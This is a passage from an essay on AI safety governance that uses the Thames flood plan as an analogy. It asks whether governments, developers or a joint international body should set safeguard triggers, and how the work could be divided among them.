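The best way to limit this danger is to keep the plan small. A company could use expert judgement to make a rough map of the few choices that are very expensive or irreversible, and leave out routine changes to filters. It should also put slow, clearly useful work such as security on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can postpone it by asking for more monitoring. Similarly, the Thames plan requires the agency to maintain its existing walls however fast the sea rises.

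Written commitments do not seem to have displaced safeguards so far, if Painter is right that they lead companies to hire more safety staff. But those commitments are fairly simple, and a large planning department might have a different effect.

### Who should hold the plan

One answer to competition and late triggers is to give the plan to a body that does not sell AI models. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to harmonise developers' commitments, verify them and enforce them. A government could then decide how much protection is enough and when a company must have it, and leave the company to work out how to provide it, somewhat as the Environment Agency sets the height and the deadline for a wall that somebody else owns.

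A government would find this harder than the agency does, because the agency can measure the tide itself, while a government depends on companies for access to unreleased models. METR's recent access to Anthropic suggests that outsiders can see enough to make a useful assessment if the company cooperates or the law requires it to.

Governments can also act badly, as the US Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 without a published standard. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that every adaptive plan has to go through a political process, which they call "a real source of 'deep uncertainty'". Giving a government control of the triggers would remove the developer's commercial reason for delay, but a new administration could then abolish the triggers.

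A national plan also cannot bind developers abroad. If the United States held its own developers to a strict trigger, it still could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. A joint body of governments and companies could cover more of the industry, though developers outside it could still ignore its measures and triggers. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would need something like this body. Its members would have to agree on what to measure before they could agree on a trigger, and Kaplan's objections to perplexity show that even this first step would be difficult.

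Governments and developers can divide the work in the meantime. Governments or a joint body are better placed to set the objective and the triggers for expensive delays, since a company loses heavily by holding back alone. Developers know their own filters, customers and security better than any agency, so they should write the fallbacks and the limits for each safeguard. They can start on these without waiting for an international agreement.
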